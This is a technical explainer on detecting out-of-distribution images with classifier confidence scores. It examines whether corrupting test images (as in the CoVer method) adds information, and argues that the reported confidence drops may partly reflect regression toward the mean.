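# Detecting out-of-distribution images by how a classifier's confidence changes under image corruption

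## How is a classifier's confidence used to detect out-of-distribution images?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying images that belong to none of those classes. The classifier cannot do this by itself because it always chooses a class from its list. For example, a network with ten animal and vehicle classes labels a photograph of a house number as a ship or a frog, often with a high probability.

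An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes in the task at hand, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* that this does not depend on what else the model was trained on, so a tree is OOD for a bird classifier even if the underlying network has processed a million trees. Image quality does not matter either. Fog changes how a photograph of a dog looks but not its class (a covariate shift), so the foggy photograph is still ID if "dog" is one of the classes.

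OOD images also differ in how hard they are to detect. A wolf is near-OOD for a classifier with a dog class, because it looks much like a dog, and a page of print is far-OOD. The distinction depends on the classifier. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured distances between image collections and sorted them into near, middle and far groups. The same set of house-number images fell in the middle group for one family of classifiers and in the far group for another.

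### From raw scores to a decision

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum over all K classes:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the logits are 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 58.32, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is what people usually mean by the classifier's confidence.

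Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the MSP as a detection score. The method needs only an already trained classifier. It computes a score S(x) for an image x, accepts the image as ID if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold, and otherwise rejects it as OOD. The cat image above is accepted at λ = 0.90 but rejected at λ = 0.95.

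Raising the threshold λ catches more OOD images but also rejects more ID images. Researchers usually choose λ so that 95% of a sample of ID images pass. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can collect samples of every kind of image that might appear.

Accuracy is a bad way to judge such a detector because, when OOD images are rare, a detector that accepts every image is still highly accurate. Researchers instead report two other numbers, both of which we can compute for an example with ten invented scores.

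| Images | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.62 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.71, 0.55, 0.48, 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The five ID and five OOD images here form 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five OOD images, those at 0.94 and 0.88 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.62 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

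FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With five ID images, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.62. It then also accepts two of the five OOD images, those at 0.95 and 0.71, so FPR95 is 40%.

A few badly scored images can account for most of a detector's errors, and FPR95 depends heavily on the least confident ID images. If the ID score of 0.62 fell to 0.50, FPR95 would rise to 60%, while AUROC would fall only to 80%. If that score stayed at 0.62 but the overconfident OOD image's score fell from 0.95 to 0.60, AUROC would rise to 96% and FPR95 would halve to 20%.

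### Confident answers to unknown images

Classifiers often give out-of-distribution images high confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on typeface characters from another collection. The MSP still reached an AUROC of 90% on the noise and 85% on the characters, because most real digits scored even higher. An MSP of 91% therefore doesn't mean that an image is 91% likely to be a digit, but ranking images by their MSP is still of some use.

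Part of the cause is the exponential in the softmax. Doubling the logits 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.936 to 0.997 without changing the order of the classes. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling up an input can have the same effect in networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These networks are piecewise linear. An input scaled up far enough in almost any direction enters a final linear region, where every logit changes in proportion to the scaling. Under a mild condition, the logits change at different rates, so the gaps between them grow without limit and the top probability approaches 1.

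The theorem does not apply directly to images, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, because pixel values lie within a fixed range and a photograph cannot be scaled up forever. It does show that nothing in the design of these networks makes their confidence drop on inputs far from the training data. Their confidence on actual photographs has to be measured.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, tested a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its mean top probability was 98% on its own test images, 84% on house numbers and 86% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a companion collection with a hundred other classes. The gap was wider for a larger network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, which averaged 80% on ID images and between 36% and 48% on five OOD collections.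 Even so, its FPR95 ranged from 53% to 72%, because enough ID images get low scores to lower the 95% threshold to where many OOD images score.

### The energy score

One response is to stop using the softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy of an image, which in its simplest form is

E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Energy is low for ID images, so the detection score is the negative energy. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, this score is log 58.32, or 4.07. Adding 6 to every logit gives 10, 7 and 6 and raises the score to 10.07, because energy depends on the overall size of the logits. The MSP stays at 0.936, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

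The size of the logits matters because training tends to raise both the top logit and the negative energy on ID images. The logarithm of the MSP equals the top logit minus the negative energy, so these two useful signals partly cancel. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image (ID) with an image of a house number (OOD). The top probabilities are 1.00 and 0.99, which barely distinguish the two images, while the negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

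Across six OOD collections, energy cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and MSP had the higher AUROC on house numbers and on textures. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes receive systematically larger logits than others regardless of the image, and that this offset becomes part of the energy. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores across several kinds of network and found that the best scores depended on the network and on how far the OOD images lay from the known classes.

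### Scoring an image against class names

The detectors described so far rely on a classifier trained on labelled examples of each class. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which each output a vector. Training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own text, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) To classify a new image, the user writes a line of text for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and picks the line whose vector is most similar to the image's. The user can switch to a different set of classes by changing the class names in these lines.

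CLIP too must pick something from the list, so it needs a detector as much as any other classifier. Ming and colleagues supplied one, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). It applies softmax to the similarities s_i and takes the largest result:

S_MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / (exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax favours the top class, and Ming and colleagues mostly set it to 1. With 100 classes, the scores are then small and close together. An image whose highest similarity is 0.30 and whose other similarities are all 0.20 gets a score of 0.0110. If the highest similarity is only 0.23, the score is 0.0103, and an image equally similar to every class name would get 0.0100. In an experiment with 100 ImageNet classes, the threshold that kept 95% of ID images was about 0.011. A detector uses only the order of the scores, so their small size does no harm,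 but a fall of 0.001 that would be trivial in an MSP is large in an MCM score.

Ming and colleagues argue that softmax helps with CLIP, even though energy did better without it on ordinary classifiers, because CLIP's similarities sit close together. An ID image is marked by how far its best match stands above the rest, which softmax takes into account and the best similarity alone does not. Ordinary training already drives the logits far apart, and softmax then exaggerates the gap. In the same 100-class experiment, adding softmax to CLIP's similarities lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points.

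### Common corruptions

In these forms, the MSP, the energy score and MCM all use one run of the model on one unaltered image. The idea of corrupting the image comes from research on a different problem, whether classifiers can cope with degraded images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote programs that simulate 15 common types of image corruption.

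| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, low resolution, lossy compression |

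Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, from barely visible to severe enough to ruin the image, for a total of 75 corruptions. Some are partly random, so every fog cloud, for example, is different. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra type per family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main 15.

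ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation images with the 75 corruptions applied, and it is meant only for testing. A network's score for each type of corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a much better classifier, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images. On corrupted images its score averaged 77%, ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, so it lost much of its advantage. All of these images were ID, which shows that corruption can substantially reduce accuracy even on images like those the classifier was trained on.

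In that benchmark, the corruption represents accidental damage to an image before it reaches the classifier. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoVer, a method that deliberately corrupts the test image and averages the scores of the original and its corrupted copies. If confidence falls further on overconfident OOD images than on ID images that began with similar scores, the corrupted copies can help separate the two groups.

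## What does a score from a single forward pass miss?

A forward pass runs an image through the network once, from pixels to logits. The MSP and the energy score depend only on the logits. If two images have the same logits, they get the same score, so a detector using either score accepts both or rejects both at any threshold, even if one image is ID and the other OOD.

Different images can share the same logits because the last layer discards information. The layer before it outputs a list of numbers called features, or activations, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) uses a ResNet-50 that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit.

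A smaller example has four features and three classes. The cat logit is the sum of features 1 and 2, the dog logit is feature 3, and the horse logit is feature 4. Image A is in-distribution (ID) and image B is out-of-distribution (OOD).

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Logits (cat, dog, horse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4, 1, 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4, 1, 0 |

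Both images have an MSP of 0.936 and an energy score of 4.07, although their features differ.

Two real photographs rarely get exactly the same score, but nearly equal scores cause the same problem. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. The MSP reached an average AUROC of 91% when the network had classified the ID images correctly, but only 68% when it had misclassified them. GRAM, a score based on statistics of the activations from early to late layers, reached 90% in both cases. Hard photographs of known classes and photographs of unknown classes often have similar top probabilities, even when their activations differ enough to separate them.

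### Changing the features before computing the logits

The well-known methods ReAct, DICE and ASH use some of this extra information. Each changes something inside the network, recomputes the logits and then usually applies the energy score.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that average activations on ID images are nearly the same from one feature to the next, while on OOD images a few features have very high averages and inflate the logits. ReAct therefore clips every feature h to min(h, c), where the limit c is typically set so that 90% of activations on ID images fall below it. In the example, a limit of 3 lowers image B's cat logit to 3 and its energy score to 3.17, and leaves image A unchanged. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clipping cut the energy score's average FPR95 over four OOD collections from 58% to 31%. But lowering c so that only 65% of ID activations fell below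 it raised FPR95 to 75%.

For every weight in the last layer, DICE averages the product of weight and feature over the ID training images. It keeps the weights with the largest averages and sets the rest to zero, the same ones for every test image. Sun and Li argue that OOD images activate many features that normally contribute little to a class, and that these small contributions add noise to the logits. If feature 1 in the example contributes little on the average ID image, dropping its weight leaves a cat logit of 2 for image A and 0 for image B. DICE reached an FPR95 of 35% on the same four collections, or 27% when combined with ReAct.

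*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH, which prunes each image's activations by setting the smallest to zero. One version also scales up the remaining activations by a factor that depends on the ratio of total activation before pruning to total activation after it. Suppose pruning half of the features leaves image A with 4 of its 5 units of activation, a ratio of 1.25, while image B keeps all 5, a ratio of 1. Image A's remaining activations are then scaled up more. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) tested the two steps separately and found that scaling alone raised AUROC while pruning alone lowered it. The method it proposed, SCALE, scales the activations without pruning them.

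All three methods can separate images A and B, and they still need only one forward pass on the unaltered image. None of them can separate two images with the same features. They also fail on some pairs with different features, because each method still ends by reducing the features to logits. With a limit of 3, for example, ReAct gives an image with features 3, 1, 1 and 0 the same logits as image A. A score can also use earlier layers of the network. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) introduces MACS, which groups the activations of several layers into clusters and checks whether the resulting pattern is typical of the predicted class. The equal-logits argument therefore applies only to single-pass scores that use nothing but logits.

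### How hard are single-pass scores to beat?

No single-pass score is best on every network. Krumpl and colleagues ranked 21 detectors, nearly all of them single-pass, on each of 56 networks. The best detector, SCALE, averaged only about fifth place. SCALE, ASH and ReAct did best, or nearly so, on the network trained with the original method, but much worse on some of the others. Newer training methods that blend images change the activation patterns these scores depend on. GRAM's average rank of 6.5 was slightly worse than SCALE's but varied less. The pairing of detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either one alone.

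Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use the geometry of a network's features to predict which score would suit it, without any OOD images. They trained the predictor on one convolutional network design, and it worked well on another. On ImageNet models, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length.

The hardest recent test uses OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that carry an ImageNet label but belong to none of the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight networks, and even the best combination of detector and network accepted 64% of these images at the 95% threshold. The best detector on six of the eight networks was also a single-pass score, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. This distance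 measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class, allowing for how much those features normally vary.

The MSP was 5 to 16 percentage points worse than the best detector on each of the eight networks. DICE and the scaling version of ASH did worse than the plain energy score on every network except ResNet-50, where DICE had earlier done so well. A method that beats ASH or DICE on a given network therefore may not beat the best single-pass score for that network.

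How much a detector can still improve depends on the OOD images. On one of the strongest networks in the same study, the best detector accepted only 1% of a collection of plant photographs, so corrupted copies could add almost nothing. Near-OOD images leave far more room for improvement, but their features may overlap with those of in-distribution images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers whose classes all come from one domain. A detector based on a separate teacher network accepted 1% of images from other domains and 81% of images from unknown classes in the same domain.

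Single-pass scores may also be able to achieve some of the remaining improvement. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combined several existing scores with feature clipping and got better results than earlier methods on both CIFAR and ImageNet.

### What corrupted copies add

Zhang and colleagues give a different motivation for CoVer. They name ReAct, DICE and ASH as methods that work on a single input, and argue that relying on one input "implicitly limits its representation dimension". The phrase conflates the image with the classifier's output for it.

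A corrupted copy adds no information about whether an image is ID, because it is made from the original and any randomness in the corruption is unrelated to whether the image is ID. A score averaged over corrupted copies is therefore still a function of the one image, as the MSP is, and a perfect detector with access to every pixel would gain nothing from the copies.

Real detectors are far from perfect and usually use only the classifier's outputs. Each corrupted copy gives them another set of logits, and together these show how the classifier behaves around the image. Suppose that blur halves feature 1 in the example and leaves the other features alone. The cat logit falls from 4 to 3 for image A and from 4 to 2 for image B, so the blurred copies separate two images that the clean logits could not. This works only because the features already differed, and ReAct separated the images without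 a second pass. In practice the two approaches may capture different information, since Zhang and colleagues report further gains from adding CoVer to ASH.

Averaging also hides how the score changes from one copy to the next. An image whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 can have the same average as one whose score stays at 0.7.

An experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues shows how much information a single pass can contain. They used SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, compares an image's vector with the vectors of class names. With only the ImageNet class names, the best of seven scores had an FPR95 of 72% on their 655 images. They then added names for things outside ImageNet and scored each image by the share of its total similarity that fell on the ImageNet names. When the added names included the correct names of the 522 unknown classes, FPR95 dropped to 6%. No working detector could know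 those names, and the best automatically generated list lowered it only to 51%. But the image vectors were the same throughout, so one pass had already captured nearly everything needed to separate these images, and the score limited detection. Zhang and colleagues' phrase is therefore fair as a description of scores that use only the logits, but if "representation" means the features, it is wrong, at least for this model.

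### When corrupted copies add nothing

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give an exact condition under which altered copies of an image are redundant. They study wrong predictions on known classes, and ask whether a classifier's answer is more likely to be wrong if it changes under mild alterations such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur. They measure how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the top probability changes.

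Both measurements depend on the logit shift, which is the altered copy's logits minus the original's. Kalita and Singh prove that the predicted class can change only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the length of the shift. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the gap is 3, so the shift must have a length of at least 2.12. A shift of that length can just close the gap by lowering the cat logit from 4 to 2.5 and raising the dog logit from 1 to 2.5. If shifts are about equally large on all images, mostly images with small gaps will change class, and the original logits are enough to identify them.

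The redundancy condition holds if, among images with the same clean logits, the shifts follow the same distribution whether the prediction is right or wrong. In that case, no score built from the clean logits and the two consistency measurements can have a higher AUROC than the best score built from the clean logits alone.

The proof uses the fact that the clean logits and the shifts together determine both measurements. Under the condition, once the clean logits are known, the shifts give no further information about whether the prediction is correct, so neither do the measurements. Given the clean logits, the probability that the prediction is correct is therefore the same with or without the measurements. Ranking images by that probability gives the highest possible AUROC, so the best achievable AUROC is also the same.

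Nothing in the proof depends on what "right" and "wrong" mean, so it extends directly to OOD detection, a step that the proposition itself does not take. Write z for the clean logits and Δ for the shifts under all the corruptions. If

P(ID | z, Δ) = P(ID | z)

then no score computed from the original's logits and the corrupted copies' logits can beat the best score computed from z. This covers CoVer with the MSP or energy, because z and Δ together give the logits of every copy.

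The comparison is with the best possible function of the logits, which nobody knows. Even where the condition holds, CoVer could beat the MSP by making better use of the same logits. The condition becomes easier to satisfy as the baseline includes more information. Shifts that are informative given the logits may be redundant given the features, and they are always redundant given the whole image.

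Zhang and colleagues claim that confidence falls further on overconfident OOD images than on ID images with similar starting scores, which comes close to claiming that the condition fails. However, images with similar scores can have quite different logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged. A larger drop at equal MSP would therefore show that the corrupted copies provide information missing from the MSP, but not that this information is missing from the logits.

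Kalita and Singh found that the condition is close to true for ordinary errors on clean images. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the shift barely separated right from wrong predictions (AUROC 51.5%). They expect the condition to fail when the clean logits are misleading, as on noisy images. It may also fail on overconfident OOD images, but that depends on how far their confidence falls compared with ID images that start at the same level.

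## Does corruption lower confidence more on out-of-distribution images?

Corruption usually lowers a classifier's confidence on ID and OOD images alike, so the argument for CoVer depends on which of them lose more. Zhang and colleagues measure the loss by subtracting the corrupted copy's score from the original's. This difference is the confidence drop:

drop(x) = S(x) − S(c(x))

S can be any detection score, and c is one corruption at one severity. The drop is negative if corruption raises the score. In the earlier example, blur lowered the cat logit from 4 to 3 for image A and to 2 for image B. Their MSP fell from 0.936 to 0.844 for image A and 0.665 for image B, so the confidence drops are 0.092 and 0.271.

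How much confidence drops depends on the initial confidence as well as on how far the logits move. Lowering the top logit by 1 reduces image A's confidence by 0.092, but would reduce it by only 0.005 for an image with logits of 8, 2 and 0, because the softmax is nearly flat close to 1. CLIP's MCM scores lie so close together that even a tiny drop can matter. We therefore need to judge a drop against the spread of scores from the same model.

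### The evidence for confidence mutation

Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs (ID) with photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals (OOD). They made a copy of each image with its contrast reduced at severity 4 out of 5, then scored the originals and the copies. They used the originals' scores to sort the images into four groups, which they call confident ID, unconfident ID, overconfident OOD and unconfident OOD.

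In both populations, the group that started higher fell further. CoVer depends mainly on the two middle groups, unconfident ID and overconfident OOD, because their original scores overlap and a detector confuses them. Of these two, the overconfident OOD images lost more confidence. Zhang and colleagues call this confidence mutation and state it formally in their Observation 3.2. If an ID image x_i and an overconfident OOD image x_o have original scores within some small tolerance ε of each other, then on average

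drop(x_i) < drop(x_o)

The support for this is mostly plots of scores before and after corruption for random samples from each group. The paper gives no value for ε, so it is unclear how closely the scores of the two middle groups match. If the OOD group's scores started even slightly higher, they also had more room to fall. The four-group comparison covers one corruption and one OOD collection. For brightness, fog, motion blur and speckle noise, Zhang and colleagues plot the scores of ID and OOD images without dividing them into these groups.

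They also present individual photographs, with maps of the regions that CLIP responded to. Under lower contrast and defocus blur, scores stayed about the same for several unconfident ID images but dropped for overconfident OOD images, such as one of a formal garden. Among the confident ID images, one score barely changed and another fell sharply. The authors picked these examples, which illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

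### The average drop goes the other way

Over all images, Zhang and colleagues believe that ID images lose *more* confidence. They write that the confidence of ID images, which starts high, "drops drastically" under corruption, and they build this into the statistical analysis in their appendix. Assumption D.1 there states that the mean ID score changes more than the mean OOD score:

|Δμ_ID| > |Δμ_OOD|

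The changes in this formula are from the original score to the average of the original and corrupted scores. With one corrupted copy, that average is S(x) − drop(x)/2, so its mean is lower than the original mean by half the mean confidence drop. The assumption therefore means that confidence drops more on average for ID images than for OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues base the assumption on their plots and do not prove it, but their detection results are consistent with it. When they scored only the corrupted copy, using contrast at severity 5, the average AUROC over four OOD collections fell from 91% to 74%. A fall in ID scores towards the OOD scores would produce such a drop, although a change in the spread of scores could also contribute.

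Zhang and colleagues claim that corruption lowers confidence more on OOD images than on ID images with similar scores. This doesn't hold for the two groups as a whole, because most ID images start with high confidence that can drop a lot, while most OOD images start near the bottom of the scale. Observation 3.2 is easy to misread because its inequality is written as an average over ID and OOD images in general, and only the accompanying text restricts it to images with similar scores.

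### Regression toward the mean

The larger drop in the overlap could come entirely from how the images were selected, through regression toward the mean. For example, students with the highest marks on one exam tend to score lower on the next, because some of them were lucky the first time, and those with the lowest marks tend to improve.

A classifier always gives the same pixels the same score, so luck here means that the score depends partly on small details that any alteration would disturb. Such details probably explain part of an unusually high score on an OOD image or an unusually low score on an ID image. When corruption disturbs them, the OOD image's score tends to fall towards the OOD average. The ID image's score tends to recover towards the ID average, which offsets part of the general loss of confidence.

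Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and the following analysis does not come from any study cited here. Suppose that clean scores average 0.70 for ID images and 0.40 for OOD images, with the same spread. Corruption lowers both averages by 0.10 without changing the spread, and the correlation between clean and corrupted scores is 0.6 in both populations. The two populations are therefore equally sensitive to corruption by construction.

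If the relationship is linear, an image's expected corrupted score is

corrupted average + 0.6 × (clean score − clean average)

For an ID image with a clean score of 0.55, this gives an expected corrupted score of 0.60 + 0.6 × (−0.15) = 0.51, a drop of 0.04. For an OOD image with the same clean score, it gives 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.39, a drop of 0.16, which is four times as large. The same formula gives the expected drop for all four of Zhang and colleagues' groups.

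| Group | Clean score | Expected corrupted score | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident ID | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Unconfident ID | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Overconfident OOD | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Unconfident OOD | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

This reproduces the published pattern. Among both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, the group with higher initial confidence loses more confidence under corruption. Overconfident OOD images also lose more than unconfident ID images.

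We can also write the difference in general terms. Let G be the gap between the ID and OOD clean averages, ρ the correlation between clean and corrupted scores, and d_ID and d_OOD the average drops. With equal, unchanged spreads, the expected drop at any given clean score is larger for an OOD image than for an ID image by

(1 − ρ) × G − (d_ID − d_OOD)

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.03, and only a perfect correlation would remove it. Matching the clean scores exactly does not change it, because the two images still come from populations with different averages.

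Both of Zhang and colleagues' claims can hold at once because of the second term. Suppose corruption lowers the ID average by 0.15 and the OOD average by 0.05. For images with a clean score of 0.55, the expected corrupted score is 0.46 for ID (a drop of 0.09) and 0.44 for OOD (a drop of 0.11). The OOD image is expected to lose slightly more confidence, even though the average ID image loses three times as much as the average OOD image.

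The corrupted copy is still useful. In the first example, two images with a clean score of 0.55 have expected corrupted scores of 0.51 and 0.39, and a detector can use that difference. The corrupted copy works like a second exam, and averaging two exams usually gives a better estimate than either one alone. But regression to the mean undermines the inference that OOD images are especially vulnerable to corruption, a vulnerability that Zhang and colleagues attribute to reliance on fine detail. Even a harmless alteration would produce a similar difference if it disturbed the scores to the same degree.

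The same problem affects the motivation for a related method, MixDiff. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) presents OOD images to which CLIP gave high scores, including a train that it classified as a bus. When the researchers blended the train with a picture of a camel, the regions that had supported "bus" lost much of their influence. A real bus changed less when blended in the same way. But they had selected the train for its high score, so some loss was likely whatever they blended it with. MixDiff compares each test image with known images of the predicted class after the same blending, which accounts for how disruptive the blending is but not for regression to the mean.

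### What a decisive test would need

Zhang and colleagues do not report the correlation between clean and corrupted scores, so their plots don't show how much of the effect is regression. A better test would sort ID and OOD images into narrow bands of clean score and report the average drop in each band, along with the correlation and average drop for each population as a whole. The formula above would then give the difference to expect from regression. A larger difference would suggest that the scores of overconfident OOD images fall further than the general behaviour of OOD images can explain.

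The test also needs a comparison with harmless changes, such as shifting the image by a few pixels or cropping it slightly. Researchers could adjust the size of the shift until scores on shifted images correlate with the original scores about as strongly as scores on corrupted images do. If shifting produces the same difference between ID and OOD images as corruption does, the effect is not specific to corruption. If corruption produces a clearly larger difference, OOD images are probably especially sensitive to it.

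Researchers could remove much of the selection problem by selecting images with one copy and measuring the drop on another. They would make two shifted copies of each image, sort the images by the first copy's score, and then corrupt the second copy. Suppose the second copy's scores before and after corruption both have a correlation of 0.6 with the first copy's score. ID images whose first copy scored 0.55 would then average 0.61 on the second copy and 0.51 after corruption. OOD images with the same first-copy score would average 0.49 and 0.39. Both groups drop by 0.10, which is the true drop in this example. If corruption disturbed the scores more than the shift did, some regression to the mean would remain.

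Kalita and Singh ran a similar test and found that the size of the logit shift barely separates right from wrong predictions. They divided the images in each run into ten bands by the gap between the top two logits, and compared right and wrong predictions only within the same band. Rises and falls in the logits both add to the size of the shift, so this measure should be less prone to regression than the confidence drop. Repeating the test to compare ID with OOD images, instead of right with wrong predictions, would address this section's question quite directly.

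Corruption has also been compared with gentler changes, again only for known classes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, took ImageNet photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly and tried to predict which ones it would get wrong after a camera recaptured them from a screen or a print. They ranked the images by average confidence over 18 corruptions and, separately, over 18 geometric and gamma changes (gamma alters the brightness of the midtones). Across 44 classifiers and under mild recapture conditions, the riskiest fifth of images by the corruption ranking contained 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures. The riskiest fifth by the geometric and gamma ranking contained 60% and 37%.

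Corruptions can therefore reveal information about an image that an equal number of gentler changes misses. Wei and colleagues caution that the corruptions and the gentler changes also differed in how strongly they affected the classifiers, so the type of change may not be the reason. Their results also show that ID images can have large confidence drops. The drop predicted failures on these ID images with an AUROC of about 77% for screens and 78% for prints, so a large drop can simply mean that the classifier's prediction for a known class is fragile. Average confidence under corruption predicted failures better, with AUROCs of 85% and 80%.

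Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, tested whether various confidence measures fall steadily as a perturbation of in-distribution images grows stronger. They found that the behaviour of every measure depended on the classifier's architecture as well as on the images, so testing one network would not be enough to settle the question.

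### Measurements on other networks

Even the average pattern may not carry over from CLIP to ordinary classifiers. Kalita and Singh also tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They applied their six mild alterations, one of which adds noise, to images from CIFAR-10 (ID), house numbers (OOD) and CIFAR-100 (OOD). The share of alterations that left the predicted class unchanged separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 68% for house numbers and 73% for CIFAR-100. When they also counted how much the top probability changed, both figures rose to 84%. Confidence must therefore have tended to change more on the OOD images, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues assume happens on average.

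The choice of score may explain the disagreement. CIFAR-10 networks give most ID images a top probability close to 1, and at that level even a sizeable change in the logits barely changes the probability. CLIP's MCM scores don't saturate in this way. The strength of the alteration may also matter, since Kalita and Singh's alterations were much milder than contrast at severity 4. They also measured the absolute change in confidence, so their result does not give the average drop.

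The type of alteration also mattered. With noise alone, the AUROC of Kalita and Singh's combined score rose to 91% on house numbers but stayed at about 85% on CIFAR-100. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that perturbations optimised to lower the score lowered it more on OOD images than on ID images. Their CIFAR-10 network had been trained to resist such perturbations. Neither study compares ID and OOD images that started with the same confidence, so neither tests Observation 3.2.

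Corruption can also make OOD images appear more like ID images under a detector's score. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) applied 22 types of corruption to OOD images and left the ID images clean. They expected this to make detection easier, because the OOD images would then differ from the clean photographs used to tune the detector in both class and corruption. They tested two detectors on a CIFAR-10 network, one based on the Mahalanobis distance and the other ODIN, which adjusts the image slightly and softens the softmax before taking the top probability.

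At the 95% threshold, both detectors accepted more OOD images under some corruptions and fewer under others. Without corruption, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 11% of images from VOC12, a collection of everyday photographs, and 7% of images from ImageNet, which was OOD in this experiment. Blurring and geometric corruptions raised these rates about fivefold. The same corruptions slightly lowered the rates for handwritten digits and for a set of photographs from the internet.

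Because the ID images and the threshold stayed the same, a higher acceptance rate means that some OOD images scored better after corruption, so their drop, measured with that detector's score, was negative. Corruption therefore does not always make OOD images easier to detect. This does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, who used a different model and score.

The experiment also does not show how the same corruptions would have changed the ID scores. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies 15 common corruptions at severity 5 to both ID and OOD images. It does so to test detectors under changed conditions, but recording each image's clean and corrupted scores in the same design would provide most of the data needed to distinguish a real difference in sensitivity from regression.

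## Why would the two kinds of image react differently to corruption?

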